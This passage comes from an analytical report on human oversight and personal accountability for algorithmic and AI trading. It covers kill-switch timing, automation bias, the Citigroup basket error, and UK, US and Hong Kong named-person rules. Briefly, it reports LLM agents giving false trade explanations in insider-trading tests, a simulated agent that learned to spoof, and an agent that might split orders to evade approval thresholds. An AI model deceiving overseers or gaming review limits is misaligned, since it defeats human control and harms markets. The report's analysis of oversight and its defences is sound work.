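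Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which don't currently include AI trading, though ipushpull mentions the requirement in its advice to trading firms.

Validation is also less useful for systems that change often. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables thought it couldn't continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. If validation takes six weeks and an agent changes every week, the validators' report describes a version that is already six updates old. When a firm can learn less before release, it has to rely more on people who watch the system as it trades.

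### Stopping a system in time

Suppose a faulty system sends 2,000 orders a second, each for $5,000 of shares, and all of them trade. A supervisor stops it after 20 seconds. By then it has sent 40,000 orders and traded $200 million. The general formula is

amount traded = r × v × t

where r is the number of orders a second, v is the value of each order and t is the time until the system stops.

A quick reaction might take twenty seconds: five before an alert appears, which is the most RTS 6 allows, ten to read it and find the faulty system, and five to press the kill switch. If the supervisor read twice as fast, the firm would trade $50 million less. A position limit of $20 million would stop the system after two seconds, before the alert appeared. That would leave the supervisor with a task people can do, which is deciding what to do with $20 million of unwanted shares.

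Having people approve each order would be impractical at this speed. If one approval takes five seconds, the firm would need 10,000 people. But if an LLM agent proposes six trades a day and each takes ten minutes to review, one person can review them all in an hour. Human approval is therefore realistic for slow agents and for large parent orders.

An incident at Citigroup in May 2021 suggests that 20 seconds is optimistic. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes it in the *Final Notice* (2024) penalising Citigroup. One of Citigroup's systems was sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT team asked the execution desk for approval, then cancelled the parent order by hand, and finished by 14:45. The system had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

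Sending that many orders at 600 a second takes almost 30 minutes. If the rate was steady, the fault had been running for about 12 minutes when the exchange noticed it, and Citigroup stopped it about 18 minutes later. Citigroup's own risk teams missed it because a software bug had switched off the check that would have alerted them to duplicate orders. A person on the loop can't react until an alert arrives, and here the first one came from outside the firm.

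A fast response matters most in runaway trading, which fixed limits already handle well. The firm may have days to act on spoofing, which the limits miss, but spoofing is hard to notice and recognize.

### Paying attention to a system that usually works

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, or to miss whatever the system doesn't point out. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that showed every event correctly, and some also had a computer aid that pointed out most events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97%. When the aid recommended something wrong, about 65% followed it, although the gauges contradicted it.

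Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a later experiment in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with help from an AI. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a weaker one.

Neither experiment involved trading, and a trader with money at stake may pay closer attention than a student. Dell'Acqua's result is still worrying for trading firms because it suggests that people may check a better system less carefully. A supervisor whose system has worked properly for 200 days in a row has good reason to expect it to work the next day too.

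Approval records don't reveal whether someone is checking trades carefully. If one proposed trade in 500 is bad, an approver who says yes to everything is right 99.8% of the time. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests looking into cases where people approve an agent's recommendations without ever changing them, and rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews.

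A firm could measure how well an approver catches bad trades by planting some in the approval queue and blocking its software from executing them. An approver who stops 12 of 20 planted trades in a month has a detection rate of about 60%, which the firm could not have learned from the ordinary record.

Trades proposed by LLM agents are harder to oversee because the approver usually reads the agent's own explanation for the trade, which may be as false as the reports in Onyame and colleagues' insider-trading tests. To catch a false explanation, the approver would also need to read the agent's messages, which might lengthen a ten-minute approval to half an hour.

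### Explanations that fit several models

A supervisor who notices something odd still has to work out what it means. Firms often try to help with a simplified explanation of the model, such as "it buys when bond prices rise". But Hall warned that several different models can fit the same explanation.

Suppose a trading model calculates a signal from two inputs, the change in bond prices (a) and the change in the currency (b). A positive signal means buy and a negative one means sell. Three candidate models calculate the signal as 2a, 2b and a + b.

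| Day | a | b | Signal 2a | Signal 2b | Signal a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Another ordinary day | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Crisis | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

As long as bonds and the currency move together, the three models do the same thing, and the explanation "it buys when bond prices rise" fits them all. In the crisis, the first model buys, the second sells and the third does nothing. A supervisor who relied on the explanation would expect all three to buy.

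Validators could tell these three apart by testing them on an invented day when the inputs move in opposite directions. But with 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs to try, and some differences between models appear only when three or more inputs move in an unusual way.

Some proposals for human oversight are almost circular, because people need to understand a system to oversee it. A workshop of the AI Consortium presented a human in the loop as one of the features that can make generative AI explainable and transparent. The FSB suggests more intense human oversight as a temporary substitute when a supplier won't tell a firm enough about its AI. Adding more overseers doesn't supply the missing information, although they may catch more of the errors that are obvious from the output.

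According to Mondaq, IOSCO warns that people may be unable to oversee some processes adequately and wants firms to consider whether an overseer knows enough about the system's design and limitations.

### Who wants to stop a profitable system

Fortunately, nobody has to be certain that a system is faulty before it makes sense to stop it. Suppose the system earns $400,000 on a normal day. One morning it behaves strangely, and the supervisor thinks there is a probability p that it is faulty and will lose $10 million by the evening. Stopping it for the day avoids the loss but gives up the profit. The firm gains from stopping, on average, if

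10,000,000p > 400,000(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 3.8%.

The supervisor's gains and losses differ from the firm's. Suppose their bonus is 5% of the year's profit, can't fall below zero, and stands at $200,000 so far. Letting the system run adds $20,000 to the bonus if all is well and wipes out the $200,000 if it isn't, so the supervisor gains from stopping it only if p is above 9.1%. At 6%, the supervisor would want to keep running a system that the firm would want stopped. Early in the year, when the supervisor has only $40,000 to lose, the threshold would be 33%.

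These calculations leave out the fear of dismissal, which would make the supervisor quicker to stop the system. They also leave out how a stop is judged afterwards, when the lost profit is easy to estimate and the avoided loss is usually invisible. If the supervisor stops a system whenever p is 6%, the system will turn out to have been working properly 94 times in 100, and each of those stops will look like a mistake even though the policy is right.

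Installing a kill switch on a trading desk doesn't give anyone the practical authority to use it. A firm could leave the decision to a risk team whose pay doesn't depend on the desk's profit, and promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Personal penalties would also change the incentives.

Human oversight can also fail when the person who sees the problem lacks the authority to act alone. In the 2021 incident, Citigroup's IT team needed the execution desk's approval. At 600 orders a second, each minute spent seeking approval meant another 36,000 orders.

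### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A year later Citigroup had a much bigger failure, which tested all four conditions at once. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice of the same day describe it. The trading algorithm was a conventional VWAP program, so the case is evidence about the people and controls around an algorithm, not about AI itself.

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a Citigroup client asked to sell futures on a world share index. A trader on the bank's Delta 1 desk in London tried to hedge part of Citigroup's exposure by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The form had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700,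 so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the size. The field they looked at multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, but most were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once with one click. The basket's total value had also triggered a soft block, but the message was at the bottom of the list and, without the data feed, couldn't show the total. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling down. A final pop-up then gave the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader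 clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system didn't accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls and rejections held back $418 billion, or 94% of the basket. The VWAP program also slowed the sales by spreading them over the day. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

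Two teams could have stopped the order sooner. The first was on leave, and another desk was covering for it. Within six seconds of the start, that desk's monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The desk didn't escalate them. Its staff were calling colleagues and checking the news at the time to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

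The trader found the mistake more or less by accident. At 09:07 they opened a risk system to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected to see a position of plus $1.075 billion but saw minus $800 million, and falling quickly. The trader needed three and a half minutes and several attempts to find and cancel the order. Citigroup was selling about $100 million a minute on average, so it made roughly $350 million of unwanted sales in that time.

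The trader noticed the problem because one number was very different from the one they expected. The 711 alerts had not had the same effect because each showed only that an order was large. This suggests that a supervisor needs a few measures to compare with a clear expectation, and that another warning would not have helped.

The simplest fix was a hard block on baskets above a fixed total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had none. Both regulators concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added one 11 days after it.

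Oversight before and after trading had also failed, according to the PRA. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never tested an order passing through several of them. In August 2020 its internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks, and warned that erroneous orders might disrupt the market. In November 2020 a trader dismissed another warning in the same kind of pop-up and explained that traders saw it frequently. The PRA had complained about Citigroup's controls year after year. Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff found, but its London desk still had no block on the total size of a basket.

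The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of £61.6 million after 30% discounts for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### Setting limits instead of approving trades

A common response to these problems is that people should set a system's purpose and limits instead of supervising individual trades. The FSB calls this "human-in-command" and has in mind highly autonomous systems, such as AI agents. People decide how much autonomy the AI has, set its guardrails and manage its overall impact.

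In May 2026, regulators warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* on the news site Risk.net. They wanted firms to allocate responsibility for the whole process. One of the officials was from the Bank of England and another was from an international body, named as the FSB in one version of the article and IOSCO in another. Sarah Breeden also voiced doubt at a central bankers' forum in Sintra about relying on a human in the loop, according to Banking Exchange.

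Regulators still insist on human oversight while conceding that it can't keep up, which Shaping Tomorrow sees as a contradiction. The contradiction mostly disappears if regulators mean a different kind of oversight in each case. Breeden doubts that people can approve every action. That doubt doesn't apply to a person who spends a week choosing a position limit, or to one who approves six trades a day.

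The Citigroup case supports human-in-command up to a point. Deciding in advance to cap baskets at $4 billion would have done more than the trader and both teams did together, and it would have required neither quick reactions nor an understanding of the algorithm.

But people forget limits, or change them badly. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised this to 15%. Nobody reviewed it for more than two years, and on 2 May 2022 it suspended only eight orders. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk, who didn't know they needed approval, changed the maximum size of their automatic quotes about 985 times without it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but Citigroup wasn't really in control of limits that traders could change without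 its knowledge.

Firms could reduce this problem by giving every loosened limit an expiry date. A limit that someone raises from 5% to 15% in a crisis would return to 5% after a month unless someone renewed it and gave a reason. If people forgot to renew it, the system would become too cautious and traders would complain, whereas they might not notice a limit that stayed too loose.

Setting objectives is harder than setting limits. Byrd's simulated agent learned to spoof because its reward counted only profit and message costs, and a committee reviewing that reward would have seen nothing sinister in it. Nobody knows Val's exact reward, so a committee would have no written objective to approve. A firm can approve a goal in good faith and learn what behavior it produces only when the system pursues it. The firm therefore still needs people to investigate suspicious patterns afterwards, when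 they have days to look at a case.

People can also approve only the actions that matter most. The FSB suggests requiring approval by one or two people for an agent's transactions above a certain value. If an agent makes 200 trades a day and five of them exceed $1 million, one person could review those five properly in under an hour. The threshold has to apply to the agent's total purchases over the day as well as to each trade. Otherwise, an agent that has learned to avoid delays could split a $3 million purchase into four orders of $750,000, and nobody would review them.

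## Rules that make a named person responsible

Named-person rules require an identified individual in the firm to answer for tasks such as choosing the value above which a person must approve a trade, or noticing when staff loosen a limit and forget about it. British rules focus on the people who approve an algorithm and the senior managers above them, while American rules focus on the people who design it and the chief executive. The main argument for such rules is that regulators can't see inside an AI model, so they need someone in the firm with a personal reason to look.

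### Four roles and three kinds of responsibility

Suppose a London bank adds a neural network to its VWAP algorithm to forecast trading volume. A lead developer builds the network, an approver decides whether the bank may use it, and a trader runs the algorithm every day. A senior manager heads the business they work in. In a small trading firm one person might do all four jobs, while in a large bank a committee might do each one.

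"Responsible" can mean at least three things. Responsibility for a task means that the task is someone's job. Accountability to a regulator means having to explain one's actions and possibly being fined or banned. Liability for loss means having to pay whoever lost money.

If the network forecasts far too much volume, the algorithm might buy too quickly and cost a client £300,000. The developer was supposed to test the network on faulty data, and the senior manager may have to explain to the FCA why nobody did. The client will normally claim the £300,000 from the bank, which has a contract with the client and far more money than any employee. Named-person rules deal mainly with accountability, so the manager can be penalised without the client being compensated, or the reverse.

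### What RTS 6 requires of people

Besides setting fixed limits, RTS 6 requires firms to have clear lines of accountability, including procedures for approving the development, release and updating of an algorithm. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each release and substantial update. Risk control and compliance must be separate from the trading desk, so that traders can't hide unauthorised trades.

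A firm needs enough staff who understand its algorithms, trading strategies, testing, monitoring and legal duties. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but they must stay in touch with people who know the details and always be able to reach whoever can press the kill switch. A firm that buys its software from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements.

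The yearly review involves three groups. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it.

These are all duties of the firm. RTS 6 requires someone to authorise a release, but it doesn't make that person register with a regulator or face a penalty if the decision turns out badly.

### Britain's senior managers and certified staff

Britain adds personal accountability through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The regime has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and other financial firms since December 2019 (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*). The most senior people need a regulator's approval before they start. Firms certify a larger group whose jobs could cause significant harm. Conduct rules, such as those on integrity, skill and care, apply to both groups and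 to most other staff.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person is in charge of. A manager whose statement includes algorithmic trading will find it hard to claim that someone else was responsible for it.

The statement doesn't make the manager guilty of every failure, though. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the regulator has to show that:

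- the firm broke a rule;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so; and
- the manager didn't take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent or stop the breach.

In 2013 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would have made senior managers in banks prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the rule in 2016 before it took effect.

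Suppose two banks suffer the same runaway order because a check for duplicate orders had stopped working. At one bank, the senior manager had read a report about the broken check in March and done nothing by June. At the other, the manager had arranged monthly tests of the check, asked to see the results, and had no reason to doubt them. Both banks broke the rules and lost the same amount, but only the first manager is likely to have failed the reasonable-steps test. Managers may delegate, but according to Buckley and colleagues, they must choose a suitable person and then make sure that person does the job.

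It isn't always obvious which senior manager answers for an AI trading system. Since 2018 the PRA has expected banks to identify a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and to keep an inventory of their algorithms. In SS1/23, its guidance on model risk, the PRA also expects a senior manager to take overall responsibility for managing the bank's models, though the guidance covers only banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators see no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI, and expects the focus in many firms to be on the chief operations function, which usually runs technology. A faulty trading network could therefore involve the head of trading, the head of operations and whoever is in charge of model risk. Unless their statements of responsibilities fit together, each may believe that another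 was checking it.

The FCA also has a certification function for algorithmic trading, which applies to staff below the senior managers. It covers people who approve the release of a trading algorithm, a material change to one, or a combination of several. It also covers people who monitor or decide whether an algorithm's use complies with the rules. The firm must check at least once a year that each of them is fit and proper for the job, and issue a certificate. Someone who only writes the code doesn't need this certificate.

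These rules may become lighter. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* says the government and regulators aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust. In July 2025 the Treasury had proposed taking the certification part out of legislation, so that regulators could replace it with more flexible rules. The details of any replacement matter a lot for trading algorithms, because certification is the part of the regime that covers the person who approves them.

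### American developers and chief executives

In the United States, FINRA has since January 2017 required registration for anyone at a broker who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and for anyone who supervises that work day to day. They must pass the same qualification exam as securities traders.

In a team of twelve programmers, FINRA's rule may require only the lead developer and the supervisor to register. FINRA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as an automated system that generates or routes orders, but excludes systems that only pass complete orders on to a market. The rule covers shares and debt that can convert into shares, so it does not apply to a developer who works only on currency or government bond algorithms.

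The exam is meant to ensure that developers know the trading rules. This could help with the spoofing problem in Byrd's simulations, because a developer who has studied market manipulation should notice when nothing in an agent's reward discourages fake orders. But the exam doesn't test what the finished agent has learned.

The market access rule also requires a broker to review the effectiveness of its risk controls at least once a year. The chief executive, or someone in an equivalent post, must then certify that the controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place. The certificate covers the controls around the algorithms rather than each algorithm, so a broker with 500 algorithms needs only one.

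The United States has no general equivalent of Britain's senior managers regime for trading firms. Buckley and colleagues noted in 2021 that the Federal Reserve had proposed a similar approach for the largest institutions but hadn't adopted it.

### Hong Kong's managers in charge

Hong Kong's rules combine features of both systems. Buckley and colleagues explain that, since 2016, securities firms have had to appoint a "Manager-in-Charge" for each core function, including key business lines, risk management, IT and compliance. One manager can cover several functions in a smaller firm. The board must approve a document that sets out senior managers' roles and reporting lines.

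For electronic trading, the Securities and Futures Commission's code of conduct also requires at least one responsible officer to manage and supervise the trading system as a whole. The firm must make sure that the people who design its trading algorithms, and those who may use them, are suitably qualified.

A circular the Commission issued in November 2024 makes senior management responsible for governing generative AI language models throughout their life, with suitably qualified staff from the business, risk, compliance and technology functions. It classifies investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses. Trading the firm's own money is not on that list, but the general duties still apply if the trading agent uses a language model in regulated business.

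### One algorithm from design to yearly review

Suppose the London bank and a New York broker each build a VWAP algorithm that uses a neural network to forecast volume. Each firm uses its algorithm to trade shares for clients.

| Stage | London bank | New York broker |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | The lead developer follows the conduct rules but needs no personal approval from a regulator | The lead developer and the day-to-day supervisor register with FINRA |
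| Release | A certified person, chosen by senior management, authorises it | Neither FINRA's registration rule nor the market access rule names an approver |
| Daily use | The trader in charge and the risk function watch it, and a certified person judges whether it still complies | A registered person monitors its performance |
| Substantial update | A certified person authorises it | Whoever is primarily responsible for the change registers |
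| Yearly review | The risk function writes a report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it | The chief executive certifies the firm's controls |
| Throughout | A senior manager answers for algorithmic trading under a statement of responsibilities | The firm remains responsible for the algorithm and for supervising its staff |

The New York broker can name a registered developer if the network fails because of a badly chosen design, and the London bank can name a certified approver if it fails because the firm released it too early.

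AI makes some of these entries harder to fill in. If the network retrains itself every night, no person makes or authorises the change. The sensible reading is that whoever approved the retraining procedure is responsible for the resulting changes, but the rules were written for code that people edit and don't include this provision. Firms would also have to decide how much a network can change before the accumulated changes count as substantial.

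The designer of an LLM agent may be hard to identify. The definition of an algorithmic trading strategy probably covers an agent that generates orders, but part of the agent's strategy is in its prompt. A trader who rewrites the prompt could change the agent's behaviour more than a programmer who rewrites half its code. In the ReguSim experiments, GPT-6 Astra's orders failed the rule checks more often with an "aggressive" prompt than with a "conservative" one. A careful broker would therefore treat whoever writes the prompt as a possible designer and check whether that person has to register.

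The people who trained the underlying language model usually work for an AI company that isn't a financial firm, so they don't register with FINRA or hold a certificate from the bank. When a broker buys an algorithm ready-made, FINRA requires the person who monitors its performance to be registered. This gives the regulator someone to question, though that person may know very little about how the supplier trained the model.

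### Why make a person responsible

Buckley and colleagues argue that personal responsibility should be central to regulating AI in finance. They gave a shorter version of the argument on an Oxford law blog. There, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, in *Regulating AI in Finance*, offer three reasons why outside supervision is unlikely to work well:

- Information about what an algorithm can do is unevenly shared between its developers, its users, regulators and consumers.
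- The algorithm's behaviour depends on its data, so the same system can act differently with a different source.
- AI systems interact with one another, sometimes with unexpected results.

A regulator who inspected the London bank's network in January might therefore learn little about what it will do in June, after the bank has switched data suppliers and rival firms have changed their systems. Zetzsche and colleagues think supervising AI by traditional means alone would be nearly impossible, even with unlimited resources.

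A senior manager at the firm can demand an explanation from the developers, pay for more tests, replace a supplier or refuse to release the system. Making the manager personally responsible gives them a reason to use those powers. Under such rules, Zetzsche and colleagues write, managers answer for themselves, their staff, their outside contractors and their IT, including AI. Managers would no longer be excused because nobody could have understood the model, since releasing it anyway was a decision.

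Buckley and colleagues would also require managers to investigate an AI system before using it (AI due diligence) and to make sure that someone could explain it. A firm couldn't waive either duty. Some firms would also have committees to review their AI.

A simplified example shows how personal responsibility is supposed to work. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost the bank £100,000 and have a 2% chance of preventing a £10 million failure. The tests would save the bank £200,000 on average, so it should run them. But the delay would cost the manager £20,000 in bonus, and the manager may have moved to another job by the time a failure appears. Without a personal penalty, the manager has a reason to skip the tests.

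Now suppose that a penalty would cost the manager £2 million in fines and lost earnings. The manager gains from running the tests if

p × q × L > c

where p is the 2% chance of a preventable failure, q is the chance that the regulator penalises a manager who skipped the tests, L is the £2 million and c is the lost bonus. The left side comes to £40,000 × q, so the manager gains from testing only if q is above 50%. With a bonus loss of £5,000, q would need to exceed only 12.5%. Managers also care about their reputation and about doing a good job, which the formula leaves out. Still, a rule that nobody expects the regulator to enforce gives them little financial reason to test.

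The argument is strongest when the manager could find the problem but has no reason to look. For example, a simple test would reveal that a duplicate-order check has stopped working. The argument is weaker when nobody can find the problem. The first of the three reasons also applies to a firm's own managers, who use the algorithm but know less about it than its developers. If nobody knows Val's exact reward, threatening Val's manager won't reveal it. Managers also can't see what rival firms' systems are doing.

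Buckley and colleagues propose that firms use only AI they can explain. Applied strictly, this rule would probably stop a bank from using Val at all. That would prevent Val's errors, but the bank would also give up the patterns that only such a model can find. Elsewhere in the article, they suggest that the explanation a system needs should depend on its risk and impact, which is more practical but leaves the manager less certain about how much is enough.

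They also say that regulators will find it increasingly hard to prove fault when an AI system fails, because regulators may be unable to establish how the system worked. This is a problem for their own proposal if the manager is liable only for failing to take reasonable steps. The proposal works better when the regulator can judge the manager's conduct without understanding the model, for instance by asking whether anyone tested it, who read the results, and what they did about them. So in their argument, due diligence may prevent the failure, and it is also the manager's defence if the failure happens anyway.

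### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is the most detailed official study of how well Britain's regime might work as AI becomes more autonomous. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the review, which drew on responses from firms and other groups, research on international approaches and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

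The FCA's review covered retail finance and left out wholesale markets except where their effects might spill over to consumers, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. Its findings about the senior managers regime are still relevant to trading because the regime applies to both retail and wholesale businesses.

The review judges the regime at five stages, which differ in how much the AI does by itself. An "Operator" uses AI as a tool when needed, a "Collaborator" works with it more closely, and a "Consultant" consults it. An "Approver" mainly signs off what the AI proposes, and an "Observer" monitors results while the AI acts continuously within preset limits.

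TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the review found the regime robust for the first three stages. More delegated and autonomous AI strains the regime because the AI's decisions are harder to see into. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the review warns that, without guidance from regulators, opaque decisions and model drift (changes in a model's performance over time) could make it harder for the regulator to identify who was responsible in practice. Senior managers could also find it harder to exercise "meaningful human control" and to prove that they did.

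Trading programs have long operated at the Observer stage. A market maker's program changes its quotes within preset limits while a trader watches, and British law provides for an approver, a trader in charge and a senior manager for such programs. This suggests that autonomy alone doesn't make these rules unworkable. Opacity is the newer problem. When a conventional program fails, investigators can usually trace the failure to a line of code and find out who wrote and approved it, as the SEC did with Knight's router. If a neural network switches from buying to selling, there may be no such line. The fault could lie in the data, the training, the test plan or the decision to use the network, and a different person might have been in charge of each.

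The review also expects firms to be able to reconstruct how AI reached a decision. Freshfields quotes the review's statement that a "useful answer is not enough if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed". This expectation is stricter than FMSB's advice to monitor outputs rather than interpret complex models. A senior manager who followed FMSB's advice might have good evidence that the trading stayed within its limits but be unable to explain why the model made a particular trade.

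Even so, the review recommends neither AI-specific rules nor a major reform. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Firms had said much the same three years earlier, in response to a consultation on AI. The Bank of England's summary of the responses, *FS2/23* (2023), reports that respondents thought existing governance structures and the senior managers regime were enough to deal with AI risks. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, so their agreement is weak evidence that the existing rules work.

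They did want to know what "reasonable steps" means for AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked for practical guidance by the end of the year on accountability and the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial* (2026) reports the review's view that clearer guidance, supported by monitoring and tools for checking AI, could make firms more confident about adopting advanced systems. Guidance could also weaken managers' incentive to look for problems it doesn't cover. If the FCA listed five steps, some managers would take only those five.

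### The FCA's examples of good practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA committed to this in March, in response to a recommendation from the Treasury Committee. The examples include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements. They apply to any regulated firm that uses AI in its regulated activities, so they cover trading desks as well as retail businesses.

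Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for individual senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and responsible for its risks from the design stage. This suggests that the head of trading should answer for a trading network, even if the chief operations officer runs the computers it uses. The article also reports that senior managers don't have to be technical experts, but must understand the system well enough to oversee and challenge its use.

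For the London bank's forecast, that could mean the head of trading should know what data the network uses, how large its errors were in testing, what happens when the data feed fails, and who can switch the network off, but doesn't need to know how its layers work. A manager who can't get a clear answer to one of these questions has a good reason to delay the release.

The FCA found that some firms had added governance only after they started using an AI tool. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), these firms had no clear route for escalating risks or challenging decisions when risks emerged, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. RTS 6 already requires an approval procedure for trading algorithms, so a trading desk without such a process would probably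 be breaking a rule as well as falling short of good practice.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) says the FCA found that many firms still invest too little in governance. In one example of good practice, a firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses of AI before release. In examples of poor practice, firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA also said that incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses. If firms follow this, a senior manager could learn about a flaw from a report of a bad order that a fixed limit blocked, before a similar order gets through.

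Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents. A senior manager can't answer for an agent without knowing it exists. An LLM agent may be much easier to set up than a conventional trading algorithm, so an inventory could soon be out of date unless the firm refuses market access to unlisted agents.

The publication leaves a lot of the Treasury Committee's question unanswered. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). The head of a trading desk has more guidance than most senior managers, because RTS 6 sets out tests, limits, approvals and reviews that a firm can document. It gives much less detail on how often to retest a network that changes every night, or how much of a supplier's model a manager must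 understand before letting it trade.

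## Whether a responsible person means a controlled system

Making a named person responsible improves control when that person could have found the fault and had the power to fix it. It does much less when nobody could have found the fault, or when good paperwork protects the manager as well as a working safeguard would. British regulators have rarely punished senior managers for poor oversight. In the case closest to AI trading, the fine was less than six weeks of the manager's income.

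The argument for a named-person rule has five premises:

- The regulator can identify the right person.
- That person can foresee what the system might do and can influence it.
- A penalty is likely enough and heavy enough to matter to them.
- Fear of the penalty leads to better controls, not just better paperwork.
- The harm comes from something within the firm's reach.

If any of these is false, a firm can comply fully with the rule and be no better at preventing, detecting, stopping or correcting a failure.

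### Finding the right person

Software can't pay a fine or be dismissed, so Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, take "AI accountability" to mean that the people who develop an AI system, or the firms that deploy it, answer for what it does. They want future regulation to concentrate on developers and data, which is difficult when a firm buys its model from someone else.

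Suppose the London bank connects an LLM agent to its order system. An AI company trained the model, a software vendor linked it to market data, a news service supplied the headlines and a trader wrote the prompt. The agent misreads a headline and sells £30 million of shares at a loss. All four contributed to the loss, but none would have caused it alone. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

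Sharing a job can also make a failure more likely. One person who knows that a check is their job might do it nine times in ten. If four people share the job and each expects the others to do it, each might check only one time in five. The chance that nobody checks is then 0.8⁴, or 41%, compared with 10% for the single person.

British rules assign responsibility according to who was in charge, which is easier to establish than who caused the failure. The Mills Review takes the same approach to AI. In a passage that Slaughter and May quote, it says that firms and individuals stay accountable even for model behaviour "outside their direct control". A regulator can therefore usually find a responsible person at a British bank, even if the bank bought the whole system. It is harder to establish whether that person could have done anything about the failure.

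### Reasonable steps for a system that keeps learning

A manager doesn't have to predict the exact failure. Nobody could have known that Val would start selling bonds at 11:02, but a manager can know that a neural network might reverse its signal for no good reason. Byrd's experiments likewise showed firms that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof. As this research accumulates, managers can less credibly say that nobody could have foreseen such failures.

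Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England says a manager can't excuse a failure by arguing that the model behaved differently from its simplified explanation. Choosing a highly complex model over a simpler one is an explicit decision, so if the difference between the two causes a problem, the manager is responsible for that difference.

This suggests keeping the simple model running alongside the complex one. Suppose the simple model forecasts that 10% of the day's trading will happen in the next ten minutes, and the neural network forecasts 40%. The network may be right, but the bank could make the algorithm trade at the slower pace until someone has looked at the difference. This would give the manager some influence over the part of the system that the simple explanation leaves out.

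A system that retrains itself every night needs another kind of check, which compares each new version with the last one that people approved. Suppose the bank instead compares each morning's version only with the previous day's, using 500 test situations, and blocks any update that changes more than 2% of the decisions. If every night's training changes a different 1%, each update passes, but after 60 nights the system could be making different decisions in 60% of the situations. Comparing each version with the approved one would reveal the problem on the third morning, when 3% of the decisions had changed.

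The law doesn't say whether the limit should be 2% or 5%, and a regulator will judge the choice after something has gone wrong. A manager can still do several things that would look reasonable whatever the exact number:

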